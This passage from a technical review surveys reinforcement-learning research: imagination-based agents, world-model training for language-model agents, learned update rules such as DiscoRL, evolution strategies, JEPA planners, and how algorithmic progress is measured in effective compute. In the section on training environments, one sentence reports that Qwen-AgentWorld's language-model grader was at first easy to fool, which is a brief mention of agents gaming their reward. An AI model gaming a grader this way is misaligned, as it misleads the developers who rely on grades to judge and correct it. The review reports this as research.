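A learned model can also help when an agent is choosing an action. In Sokoban, one careless push can leave a box permanently stuck. *Train an Imaginative Agent* (October 2026) presents Agima, a single network whose weights serve as both policy and world model. Agima proposes an action, generates an image of the board after that action, and uses the image to choose the next action. It can read and generate both text and images, and has 14 billion parameters, half of them active at a time.

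Agima first learns from worked examples. The simplest show it following one plan and generating an image of each result. Others show it testing an alternative action at an uncertain point or comparing two complete plans. Agima then trains with GRPO, receiving a reward of 1 for solving the task and 0 otherwise. This second stage trains only its text output, not its images.

Agima trained on easy versions of four tasks and was tested on harder ones. In Sokoban, for example, it trained with two boxes and was tested with four. The control was the same network trained on the same tasks to output actions without pictures. The table gives success rates after the first stage, when the agent saw the real environment only once every five actions. In PushT, the agent pushes a block into position.

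| Version | Sokoban | Pacman | Maze | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pictures | 2% | 1% | 23% | 1% |
| Agima | 40% | 37% | 40% | 18% |
| Agima with blank pictures | 1% | 0% | 8% | 1% |
| Agima with correct pictures | 43% | 81% | 69% | 47% |

The last two rows show how Agima performs when it plans with blank or correct pictures instead of its own predicted ones. Blank pictures ruin performance, but that alone is weak evidence that Agima uses what the pictures show, since the network never trained on blank pictures and might fail on any strange input. Correct pictures more than double the success rate in Pacman, so Agima does use their content, and errors in its own predictions greatly lower its success rate there. In Sokoban, those errors have almost no effect on the success rate.

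Imagined pictures serve here mainly as a substitute for real observations. When Agima saw the real environment after every action, it solved 84% of the Pacman games. When it got no new observations, its success rate fell to 6% in Pacman and 3% in the maze. The choice of base network can matter more than the pictures. With a real observation every three actions, a different network, Qwen3-VL-8B, solved 85% of the mazes without pictures, while Agima solved 59%. Drawing a picture after every action also takes extra computation, so the comparison with the control does not match the amount of computation used.

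Comparing whole plans helped further on some puzzles. On two-box Sokoban boards designed to contain traps, it raised success from 22% to 60%, with no real observations along the way. On four-box boards it didn't help, with success at 24% compared with 27% without it. During reinforcement learning, Agima learned to picture one plan and consider another only if the first seemed likely to fail, instead of always picturing two. It was rewarded only for success, not for planning this way.

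Robots can use a model for such comparisons without running it every time they act. In *Imagine-RL* (Hu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), only the critic uses the world model. For each candidate movement, the model predicts the next ten steps of compressed camera features and of torque, the turning force in the robot's joints. The critic uses these predictions to evaluate the movement, giving them less weight when the model's recent predictions were poor. Its evaluations are then used to train a small actor that steers a frozen VLA.

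On four real tasks, such as plugging in a USB connector, a method with a world model raised the average success rate by 23.6% over a similar method without one, with 50 attempts per task. Hu and colleagues' 60% improvement over the original VLA is relative, so a robot that succeeded 50% of the time would improve to 80%.

### Does learning to predict make a better policy?

Learning to predict might help an agent even if it never runs a simulator, as it did for SPR and MR.Q. The Qwen Team gave a 35B model only the reinforcement-learning stage of world-model training. In each exercise, the model predicted one response from an environment without calling any tools. The team then tested it as an agent without further training.

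| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4 | 62.3 | 71.3 |

The first two rows of software tests and the terminal test resemble the prediction exercises, but the last three benchmarks cover domains that the exercises did not include. The model also became better at predicting results while it worked. On Terminal-Bench, 78.3% of the explicit predictions in its reasoning were right, up from 69.9%. In one task, a mail server kept rejecting a message. The original model predicted that a new routing rule would fix this and ran out of time. The trained model correctly inferred that the server checks its list of recipients before routing, and changed the list.

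However, the model was compared with itself before the extra training, not with a model that received as much reinforcement learning on something else. It was also an unfinished in-house version when the extra training began. The released Qwen3.5 model of the same size, which had no world-model training, scored 65.4 on Claw-Eval and 47.9 on QwenClawBench, about the same as the in-house version after world-model training. Ordinary training might therefore have improved the in-house version about as much, and we can't tell from these results how much world-model training would add to a finished agent.

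### Can a capable agent lack a world model?

The model got 69.9% of those predictions right even before the extra training, so it had already learned a lot about how computers respond. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a certain kind of agent must have learned how its environment responds, however it was trained.

Their agent receives a goal as an input and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, and its *depth* n is the number of subgoals. It can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer. The theorem assumes that

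- the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules never change, and every state can be reached from every other;
- the agent sees the full state and its policy is deterministic;
- for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

Under these conditions, the policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

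$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof estimates the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose the toy environment restarts in S after each episode, and waiting leads to either a red or a blue version of M. The agent will wait in S 100 times, and it must choose between the goal of seeing red at most k times and the goal of seeing it more than k times. A competent agent picks the more likely goal. If its choice switches when k reaches about 30, then red must come up about 30% of the time. This method works even if no part of the network was designed to store that probability.

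For a transition with a probability of one half and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 at depth 11, 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. For a rare event with a true probability of 0.01, the maximum error at depth 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore be competent by this definition and still know little about rare accidents.

Richens and colleagues also recovered accurate models from trained agents that strongly violated the competence assumption. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later removed two of the more restrictive assumptions, so the result also covers agents that act partly at random or cannot see the full state.

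The theorem applies regardless of the training method, so model-free training doesn't necessarily leave an agent without a model. An agent that learned purely from rewards would contain one if it became competent at enough goals.

But most model-free agents discussed so far don't meet that condition. Rainbow and BBF learn to maximise one reward in one game. In the original toy environment, the best policy is to wait in S and take in M whether the reward for taking in M is 2 or 300, so we can infer little about M from that policy. The thousand-layer agents accept goals, but each goal is a single state to reach, and the theorem gives no useful bound at depth 1. Richens and colleagues also proved that nothing can be recovered from an agent that is guaranteed only to reach goals in the next step.

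A language-model agent that follows long, varied instructions is a better candidate. Whether it qualifies depends on how close to optimal its performance is on the relevant goals, which is hard to measure outside small environments.

The theorem also doesn't show that an agent plans with the model its policy contains, that anyone could easily find that model in the agent's weights, or that training on predictions helps. The Qwen Team cites it as a reason to build world models, but it can equally support the opposite conclusion. If every sufficiently general agent ends up with a model anyway, a separate one is worth building only if it makes learning more efficient or decisions better. The robot experiments with RISE are stronger evidence of these benefits than the theorem is.

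## Have unconventional learning methods outperformed standard ones?

The agents described so far use hand-written rules to update their networks from experience. Some researchers have replaced those rules or another central part of the standard design. The clearest success is DiscoRL, whose learned update rule beat the best hand-written algorithms on Atari. Evolution strategies and joint-embedding models have also produced large gains, but mostly on narrow tests or when compared with similar methods.

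### DiscoRL: a learned learning rule

Researchers designed critics to predict future reward because they thought this prediction would be useful, but a computer might find better things to predict. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) made an early attempt, learning an update rule in simple tasks such as grid worlds and then using it to train agents on Atari games.

Google DeepMind scaled the idea up in DiscoRL, published in *Nature* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). Besides its policy, a DiscoRL agent outputs two lists of numbers with no predefined meaning: y(s), which depends on the state, and z(s, a), which depends on the state and the action. It also outputs an ordinary action value and an auxiliary prediction about the policy.

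A second network, the *meta-network*, takes the place of the hand-written rule. Its input is a short stretch of play, including the agent's outputs, the rewards and any episode endings. It processes these from the last step to the first, so the target for one step can depend on later rewards, as a return does. For each step it produces targets, marked with hats below, and the agent changes its weights to reduce

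$$\mathcal{L} = D(\hat\pi, \pi) + D(\hat y, y) + D(\hat z, z) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

D is a distance similar to the KL divergence, and the last term trains the action value and the auxiliary prediction.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. To improve it, Oh and colleagues let a large population of agents learn from the same meta-network, each in its own environment. They then adjust the meta-network's weights η along the *meta-gradient*:

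$$\nabla_\eta J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[(\nabla_\eta \theta)\,(\nabla_\theta J)\right]$$

The first factor is how a small change in the rule would have changed the agent's weights θ, and the second is how the change in θ would affect the agent's return J. DiscoRL traces the first factor back through 20 successive agent updates.

Suppose a rule in the toy environment has one adjustable number, η, and at every update adds η to x, the number that sets the chance of waiting in S. After 20 updates x has moved by 20η, so the first factor is 20. The second factor is the policy gradient, calculated earlier as 0.0875 for the coin-tosser. The meta-gradient is therefore 20 × 0.0875 = 1.75, and because it is positive, discovery raises η.

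That rule would be useless elsewhere because it favours waiting regardless of the rewards. In an environment where taking is better, the meta-gradient would be negative. Only a rule that responds to rewards can do well in both environments, so discovering such a rule requires many different environments.

### From Atari to NetHack

The first full-scale rule, Disco57, came from the 57 Atari games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) gives its interquartile mean as 13.86, where a human tester scores 1. That was higher than any published hand-designed rule had managed, and Disco57 also took less time to train than MuZero. (BBF's 1.05 isn't comparable, since BBF had only two hours of play.)

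Disco57 had learned from the same 57 games, so its results on other benchmarks are better evidence. It beat the existing published methods on ProcGen and was competitive on Crafter. In the dungeon game NetHack, it reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition without the extra rewards or hand-made subtasks that people often add for that game.

A second rule, Disco103, was discovered using 103 environments from Atari, ProcGen and DMLab-30. It did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark reported, reaching human level on Crafter and nearly matching MuZero on Sokoban. Oh and colleagues conclude that discovery improves as the environments become more numerous and varied. But discovering Disco103 also took nearly twice as much computation (2,048 chip cores for 60 hours, compared with 1,024 for 64 hours), so it is unclear how much of the gain came from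 variety alone.

### How unconventional is DiscoRL?

DiscoRL is unconventional because it replaces the hand-written learning rule, but it keeps many standard parts. People designed the agent's outputs, the form of its loss and the procedure for discovery. The agent keeps a value function, and removing it hurt performance markedly. Oh and colleagues also used an advantage actor-critic method, from the same family as A3C, to estimate the second factor of the meta-gradient, so a standard algorithm helped train the rule that later outperformed it.

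The learned rule also bootstraps, meaning that it uses an agent's predictions for later steps to set the targets for earlier ones. When researchers altered the later predictions, the earlier targets changed strongly. Bootstrapping is one of the oldest ideas in reinforcement learning, and here it emerged from the discovery process without anyone programming it in.

The new predictions capture more than a value function does. They often spike before a large reward and carry information about how random the policy will be later. Removing them hurt performance, so the best agents needed both the old and new kinds of prediction.

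Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, found that Disco103 had also learned to handle rewards of very different sizes, partly through a memory that its meta-network carries from one update to the next. In the small game Catch, agents learned well when Luo multiplied all rewards by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. When the memory was reset after every update, they learned well only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000. DreamerV3 needed hand-designed normalisation to cope with such differences. Disco103 also had some hand-designed help, because its value output compresses large numbers with a fixed formula much like symlog.

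### Testing the released rule

Google DeepMind released Disco103's weights, so others can train agents with it. Gaspard (2026) did so in *GREMLIN* and also reran discovery on a small scale, using 16 random neural networks as environments instead of games designed by people. The networks determined what followed each action and what reward it earned. Discovery took 225 million steps, compared with about 34 billion for Disco57.

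Gaspard then trained new agents on six standard tasks for 4 million steps each. In the Atari games, agents received the contents of the console's memory instead of pictures. The table shows each method's average scores across five agents.

| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
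| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN beat the untrained rule on all six games, so training a rule even in random environments can produce gains that transfer. But it lost to DQN on all six. Disco103 beat DQN on only two, and its lead in Seaquest is well within the variation between agents.

This doesn't contradict the *Nature* result, which came from large image-based networks and 200 million steps per game. But someone with a small network and a short training run has little reason to prefer Disco103 to a decade-old algorithm.

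*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tests Disco103 on teamwork, which was not among the tasks used to discover it, and compares it with MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents. In the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained with MAPPO scored 18.49 with their training partners but 2.99 with unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with Disco103 scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners. In a navigation task, MAPPO was ahead after 131,000 steps, but Disco103 was slightly ahead after a million. The two systems also differ in network width and in how they reuse data, so the learning rule may not explain all of the differences in these results.

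### Language models that rewrite the algorithm

DiscoRL's learning rule is a neural network, so people can't read it as a set of equations. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge et al., 2026) instead uses language models to rewrite the code of SAC, PPO and DQN. The search first changes one component at a time, such as the critic's loss or the advantage calculation, and later changes several together. Most candidates get a short training run, and only the best five get full ones.

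The search improved on its starting program in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The median gains were 40% for SAC, 84% for PPO and 32% for DQN.

Those starting programs were the team's own, and some were weak. On HalfCheetah, the search raised SAC's score from 5,094 to 9,054, but a public version of SAC scores 11,002 without any search. The evolved program did worse than the public version on four of the nine tasks that had one. When Li and colleagues started from the public versions instead, the median gain fell to 2.6%. Even that is probably too high, because they picked the best of five finalists using the same three runs they reported.

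One result does look robust. In 16 of 17 SAC searches and all five PPO searches, the winning program had a critic loss that gives less weight to very large errors. This finding is useful but familiar, since DQN programs commonly use such a loss. The unconventional search procedure finds algorithms that are incremental improvements.

### Evolution strategies: learning without backpropagation

All the methods above train networks by *backpropagation*, which works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight affects the loss. *Evolution strategies* (ES) need only a score for the whole network. An ES algorithm makes N copies of the weights θ, adds different random noise ε to each, and measures how much reward each copy earns. It then moves the weights towards the noise that did well:

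$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\, \epsilon_i$$

Z is a copy's reward after subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, and α is the step size.

In the earlier coin-tosser example with x = 0, the algorithm can try x = 1 and x = −1. These versions wait in S 73% and 27% of the time, and their average returns are 1.256 and 1.094. Half the difference in returns is 0.081, close to the true gradient of 0.0875. The algorithm needs no critic and does not have to determine which action earned the reward, so it is less affected by the difficulty of long tasks with one reward at the end. With billions of weights, though, a few random directions should provide almost no information about the gradient.

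Salimans and colleagues showed in 2017 that ES could roughly match reinforcement learning in games and simulated control, with networks of at most a few million weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues applied ES to all the weights of language models, using only 30 noisy copies of the model per update. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the GRPO figures are the better of the results from two group sizes.

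| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Qiu and colleagues used the same ES settings for every model but tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each. The advantage of ES is large, but they measured it on only one kind of puzzle. GRPO gets no learning signal when every answer in a group is wrong, which may be why it barely improved the smallest model.

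Qiu and colleagues report that ES needed fewer samples too. The number of samples is a poor measure of computation here, because GRPO must backpropagate through its answers, while ES only generates them. But giving every copy its own noise is slow, since a single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix needs 16.8 million random numbers per copy.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, introduced EGGROLL, a more efficient method that builds each noise matrix by multiplying two thin ones. In the simplest case, the same matrix needs only 8,192 random numbers. EGGROLL made training billion-parameter models with many copies about a hundred times faster, reaching up to 91% of the speed of generating text alone. Sarkar and colleagues describe EGGROLL as competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks, a more modest result than the one on Countdown. *Matching Accuracy,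 Different Geometry* (2026) also reports that ES matches GRPO in accuracy.

Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that for a matrix of that size, thin noise adds only 0.098% to the variance of ordinary ES. But that variance is already so large that, by their formula, even a million noisy copies leave a squared error about 17 times the squared gradient. ES may work anyway because most random changes to a language model hardly affect its reward, though the formula doesn't show this.

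EGGROLL normally tests each noise matrix twice, once added and once subtracted. A modified version reduces computation by testing each matrix once and using the average reward of the other copies as a baseline, much as GRPO uses a group average. With equal running time, the modified version was significantly better than the original in 11 of 14 settings and significantly worse in none. On the MATH-500 benchmark, a 14-billion-parameter model gained 8.1 points. This comparison is between two evolution strategies, so it doesn't show that either beats GRPO at equal computation.

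### LeCun: predict features and plan towards a goal

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun left Meta to build world models at a startup, AMI, and considers large language models a dead end. His alternative is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), which predicts the features of what comes next instead of its pixels or words.

*The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) argues that predicting text mostly requires a model of how people communicate, because text is already a compressed record of what they know, while predicting video requires a grasp of how objects move and what happens when one hides another. It also argues that a model that must reproduce every pixel wastes capacity on details that don't matter. Predicting features instead of pixels also saves computation. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), one JEPA model plans a robot's action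 in about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for planning with generated pixels.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the strongest evidence so far. LeCun is a co-author, and several of the team work at AMI. H-JEPA stacks several world models, none of which learns from rewards. Each predicts twice as far ahead per step as the one below. Prediction would be trivial if the encoder gave every image the same features, so a second loss keeps the features varied.

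The top model plans by searching for actions that bring its predicted features close to those of a goal image. The first state in that plan becomes a subgoal for the model below, and so on down to the lowest model, which chooses the actual movements.

In a maze where the agent controls a four-legged robot from images, a single-level model succeeded in 18% of attempts. A three-level model succeeded in 73% and needed less computation for planning, while a four-level model succeeded in 63%. The lowest level's features are a poor measure of distance because they are about equally far from the goal's features almost everywhere in the maze. The higher levels discard the position of the robot's legs and keep its location, so the distance between their features and the goal's falls steadily along the corridors.

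That distance serves much the same purpose as a critic. Using it without subgoals raised the three-level model's success rate to only 22%. A competing model with subgoals but one shared set of features did roughly half as well as H-JEPA. The large gain therefore depended on both subgoals and separate sets of features.

The baseline in this experiment was another JEPA, so the result shows that hierarchy helps this kind of planner but doesn't show whether it beats an actor-critic agent. The benefit also varied by task, and the three-level model did badly at block pushing, probably because the recordings were too short to train it well. On videos of real robots, the features captured the background but not the robot until Zhang and colleagues added a loss for predicting the action between two images. They scored the robot plans against recordings and have not yet tested them on a physical robot.

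*Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), also co-authored by LeCun, describes a two-level planner that did 135% better than planning with a single-level model and 38.5% better than leading learned policies and diffusion-based planners.

The best reply to LeCun is that good prediction doesn't remove the need for a policy. *LeMario* (Bai, 2026) trained a small JEPA on Super Mario Bros. The model predicted the next five steps well and could reach nearby goals, but couldn't reliably get Mario over the first major obstacle. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trained a JEPA and a policy together, so the policy could suggest actions for the planner to evaluate. Compared with earlier JEPAs, this system raised success from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact, and planned 32 times faster. TD-MPC2 uses its policy in a similar way.

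### Sutton: keep learning while acting

Richard Sutton, who devised Dyna, has proposed an architecture called OaK (Options and Knowledge). The main argument for it is that the world is far larger than any agent, so no training set can cover everything the agent will meet, and it has to keep learning for as long as it acts. Most agents in this report stop learning when training ends.

An OaK agent would build its own abstractions in a repeating cycle. Suppose a robot learns a feature that indicates whether a door is open. It sets itself the task of opening the door and learns an *option*, a policy with a condition for stopping. It then learns a model of what the option leads to, and plans with options instead of single movements. The agent keeps the features that prove useful in planning and replaces the others.

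Sutton presented OaK as a research plan, without a complete working agent. H-JEPA gives OaK some indirect support because planning in longer steps helped it a great deal, but H-JEPA's steps have a fixed length and it stops learning before it is used. OaK also depends on deep networks that can learn indefinitely without losing their ability to adapt. Ordinary networks struggle with this even when learning a single Atari game, as the resets in BBF show.

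Luo's tests show how hard it is to measure progress in learning algorithms. When the controls in Catch suddenly reversed, Disco103, a learned rule, seemed to recover much better than DQN, a standard algorithm. But DQN had a larger replay buffer, full of experience from before the reversal. With buffers of equal size, DQN did slightly better than Disco103, and its lead grew when the buffer was emptied at the moment of the reversal.

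### Byrnes: build what the brain does

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that the human brain is a model-based actor-critic agent. On this view, a person learns a world model, a policy and a critic during life, while older circuits in the brainstem and hypothalamus supply the rewards. Byrnes's strongest argument is that human brains developed science and technology with no earlier examples to imitate, so an algorithm with that ability must exist, and it runs on very little power.

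The supporting evidence comes mostly from neuroscience. For instance, the activity of some dopamine neurons resembles a TD error, which makes it plausible that brains use something like a critic. But this doesn't show how to build a better one.

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 both have an actor, a critic and a world model, but neither learns nearly as broadly as a person does. If Byrnes is right, the difference lies in details that nobody has yet identified, so there is no specific algorithm to test against PPO or Dreamer. An algorithm that got those details right might not look unconventional, since it would still have an actor, a critic and a world model.

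## How do algorithms compare with compute, data and training environments?

Most of the experiments described so far change the algorithm and try to keep everything else fixed, but between one generation of models and the next, laboratories change the algorithm, computation, data and training environments together. To work out what each contributed, researchers have to convert them into a common unit. Dorner attributed roughly half of the progress on Atari to more samples, but could not separate better algorithms from more computation. More detailed estimates exist for language models, though the best of them cover pretraining, not reinforcement learning.

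### Effective compute

The usual unit is *effective compute*, the amount of computation an older algorithm would need to reach the same performance. If a new algorithm needs 10²⁰ arithmetic operations (FLOP) to reach a score and the older one needs 3 × 10²⁰, the new one has a *compute-equivalent gain* of 3.

Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest training runs used about 4.5 times as much computation each year, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of text prediction by a factor of about 3 each year. Together, these estimates imply that effective compute grew about 13.5-fold a year, with algorithms accounting for about 42% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

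That calculation assumes that an algorithm's gain is the same at every budget. Suppose instead that the errors of an old and a new algorithm after C units of computation are

$$E_{\text{old}}(C) = C^{-0.1} \qquad E_{\text{new}}(C) = C^{-0.15}$$

| | Budget of 100 | Budget of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Error, old algorithm | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Error, new algorithm | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Budget the old algorithm needs to match the new one | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
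| Compute-equivalent gain | 10 | 100 |

A laboratory that goes from the old algorithm with a budget of 100 to the new one with a budget of 10,000 raises its effective compute from 100 to 1,000,000, a factor of 10,000. If it changes the algorithm first, the new algorithm accounts for a factor of 10 and the larger budget for a factor of 1,000. If it raises the budget first, each accounts for a factor of 100. On a logarithmic scale, the algorithm's share of the gain is a quarter in the first case and half in the second. Both calculations are correct because part of the gain appears only when the laboratory has both the new algorithm and the larger budget, and no fact about the two algorithms determines how much of that part to attribute to each change.

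The order would not matter if the gain were 10 at both budgets. An algorithm whose gain changes with the budget is called *scale-dependent*.

This distorts an estimate more when the budgets are further apart. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new algorithms appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company used the new algorithms with the 2025 budget, the old ones would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the resulting model, which makes the new algorithms only 2.5 times as efficient. Davidson guesses that companies compare their algorithms every few months, so their own estimates are only slightly too high. Estimates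 that cover a decade are too high by much more.

### Which algorithms made pretraining more efficient?

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the changes responsible.

They first took a small transformer and removed improvements one at a time, such as its normalisation, activation function and way of encoding word positions. Most changed efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplied together, the separate gains came to a factor of 21.7 compared with an LSTM, the leading kind of network for text before the transformer. The combined gain, when measured, was only 7.9, so the improvements overlap, much as Rainbow's components do.

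Gundlach and colleagues then trained both kinds of network at several sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy target and 29 times at a harder one. A transformer without the improvements made since 2017 scaled about as well as a modern one, so those improvements seem to help by the same factor at every size. Extending the trends to 2023 budgets gives this breakdown:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
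|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| Better division of computation between model size and data | 3.7 |
| Scale-independent improvements | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The first two changes depend on scale, and they make up 88% of the total when measured logarithmically. One replaced the whole network, but the other only involved training smaller models on more text, so a change can depend on scale without radically altering the network's structure.

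The figure of 352 is the weakest part of this estimate. It is extrapolated from networks with at most 29 million parameters to budgets of about 10²² FLOP, so a small error in the slope would change it a lot. The calculated gain of 3.7 assumes that developers had followed the earlier, mistaken advice. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than Ho's estimate. That gap might come from better data, improvements nobody tested or errors in the extrapolation.

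The choice of baseline matters even more than these numbers. *Mixture-of-experts* transformers use only part of their network for each token, and Gundlach and colleagues assume that this gives a constant twofold gain over ordinary transformers. If a company trains ever larger models of this kind without inventing any new algorithms, its algorithms still appear to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but by 0% compared with ordinary transformers.

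Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the paper may understate scale dependence. Other studies found a 7-fold or 20-fold gain from mixture-of-experts, and found that the gain grows with the compute budget. Forethought's figures for 2017 to 2025 are also higher than those in the paper's revised version. They put the efficiency gain at 21,400-fold with the actual growth in budgets, doubling about every 7 months, and at 155-fold with a fixed budget of 10¹⁸ FLOP, doubling about every 13 months.

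If this is right, compute also helps researchers find algorithms. In a small experiment, a carefully tuned old method can easily beat a rough version of a better one, but with a lot of compute, even a poor implementation of the transformer would clearly beat an LSTM.

### Model recipes and training text

Gundlach and colleagues did not test changes in data. In a 2026 experiment, other researchers trained models using each of seven yearly recipes, from GPT-2's in 2019 to OLMo 2's in 2025, on each of seven yearly collections of text. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different texts are not comparable.

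At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data produced a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 from improvements in recipes. Data therefore account for about two-thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the data gain came from cleaning and selecting web text more carefully.

The researchers concluded that the two kinds of improvement hardly interact, because adding a fixed effect for each recipe and each collection explained 88% of the variation in scores. Measured in computation, however, the gains overlap. Updating both together raised efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, which is less than the factor of 44 obtained by multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7.

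The result may not hold for large models. A small model has little capacity, so the choice of training text matters a great deal. Forethought cites "A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering", which found that filtering helps when compute is limited but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Small runs also don't show one of the main benefits of newer recipes, which is keeping very large training runs from breaking down.

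### What carries over to reinforcement learning?

Both studies concern pretraining, so neither measures how much algorithms contributed to reinforcement learning. The warning about small experiments also applies to reinforcement learning. In ScaleRL, a larger batch performed worse in short runs but better in long ones.

Effective compute also stops being a meaningful measure when one method can reach a score that another never can. ScaleRL's fitted curves level off at a pass rate of 0.610 with the smaller batch and 0.645 with the larger one. If the curves are right, training with the smaller batch would not reach 0.63 with any amount of compute, so the larger batch's compute-equivalent gain at that score is infinite.

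Testing every combination of algorithm and dataset is also harder, because an agent's data depend on its policy. In the experiments with very deep networks, for instance, changing the network also changed the data. A laboratory could instead test each year's algorithms on each year's collection of environments. Forethought notes that no published work gives even a clean curve showing how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute.

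Forethought still expects the gain to depend strongly on scale. This is plausible because a model has to solve a task some of the time before it can learn from its successes, and it gets that ability from pretraining. Pretraining and reinforcement learning would then multiply each other's effects, and any division of the credit between them would be as arbitrary as in the example with two budgets.

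### More computation and more environments

OpenAI used ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, its first reasoning model. xAI's launch video for Grok 4 in July 2025 included a chart suggesting that the computation used for reinforcement learning had caught up with that used for pretraining.

At first, this growth added little to the total computation used in training. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

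Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that, early on, new reasoning techniques let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning for its model MAI-Thinking-1 to keep improving the model over many thousands of steps, with each doubling of training bringing about the same gain.

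Computation is useful only if the agent has something to practise on. For a language model, an environment consists of a task and a *grader*, which checks the result. In May 2025, Redwood Research thought that a shortage of useful environments was limiting reinforcement learning more than a shortage of computation was, and expected companies to fix this soon. That judgement is now old, but one reason demand for environments may continue is that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from tasks it always solves or always fails, so it needs harder tasks as it improves.

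More tasks don't help if the graders are as easy to fool as Qwen-AgentWorld's language-model judge was at first.

It is unclear which input environments belong to. Redwood Research suggests that it depends on how a company gets them:

- If researchers write a short program that generates thousands of tasks, this resembles an algorithmic improvement.
- If the company pays many people to build tasks by hand, this is more like buying data.
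- If existing models generate the tasks, most of the cost is computation.

A company that switched from paid workers to AI-generated tasks could therefore have much of its progress counted as "compute" instead of "data" while training on much the same tasks. Redwood Research's own best guess, which leaves out environments that people build by hand, is that algorithms for practical tasks improved by a factor of about 4.5 a year instead of 3.

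### Ord: is it mostly longer reasoning?

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, so some of their progress may come from using more computation per question. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that most of the gains have come from this longer reasoning, and that reinforcement learning itself scales badly.

The argument starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On the AIME maths competition, 100 times as much computation per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while training with 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. On average, a tenfold increase therefore added about 30 points for computation per answer and 16 for training. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take a 10,000-fold increase. This fits the chart for o3, whose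 score rose from 26% to 88% as training increased 10,000-fold.

Ord also compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the earlier model it was probably built from. Here are the gains in percentage points:

| Benchmark | From training, with answers of equal length | From longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 |

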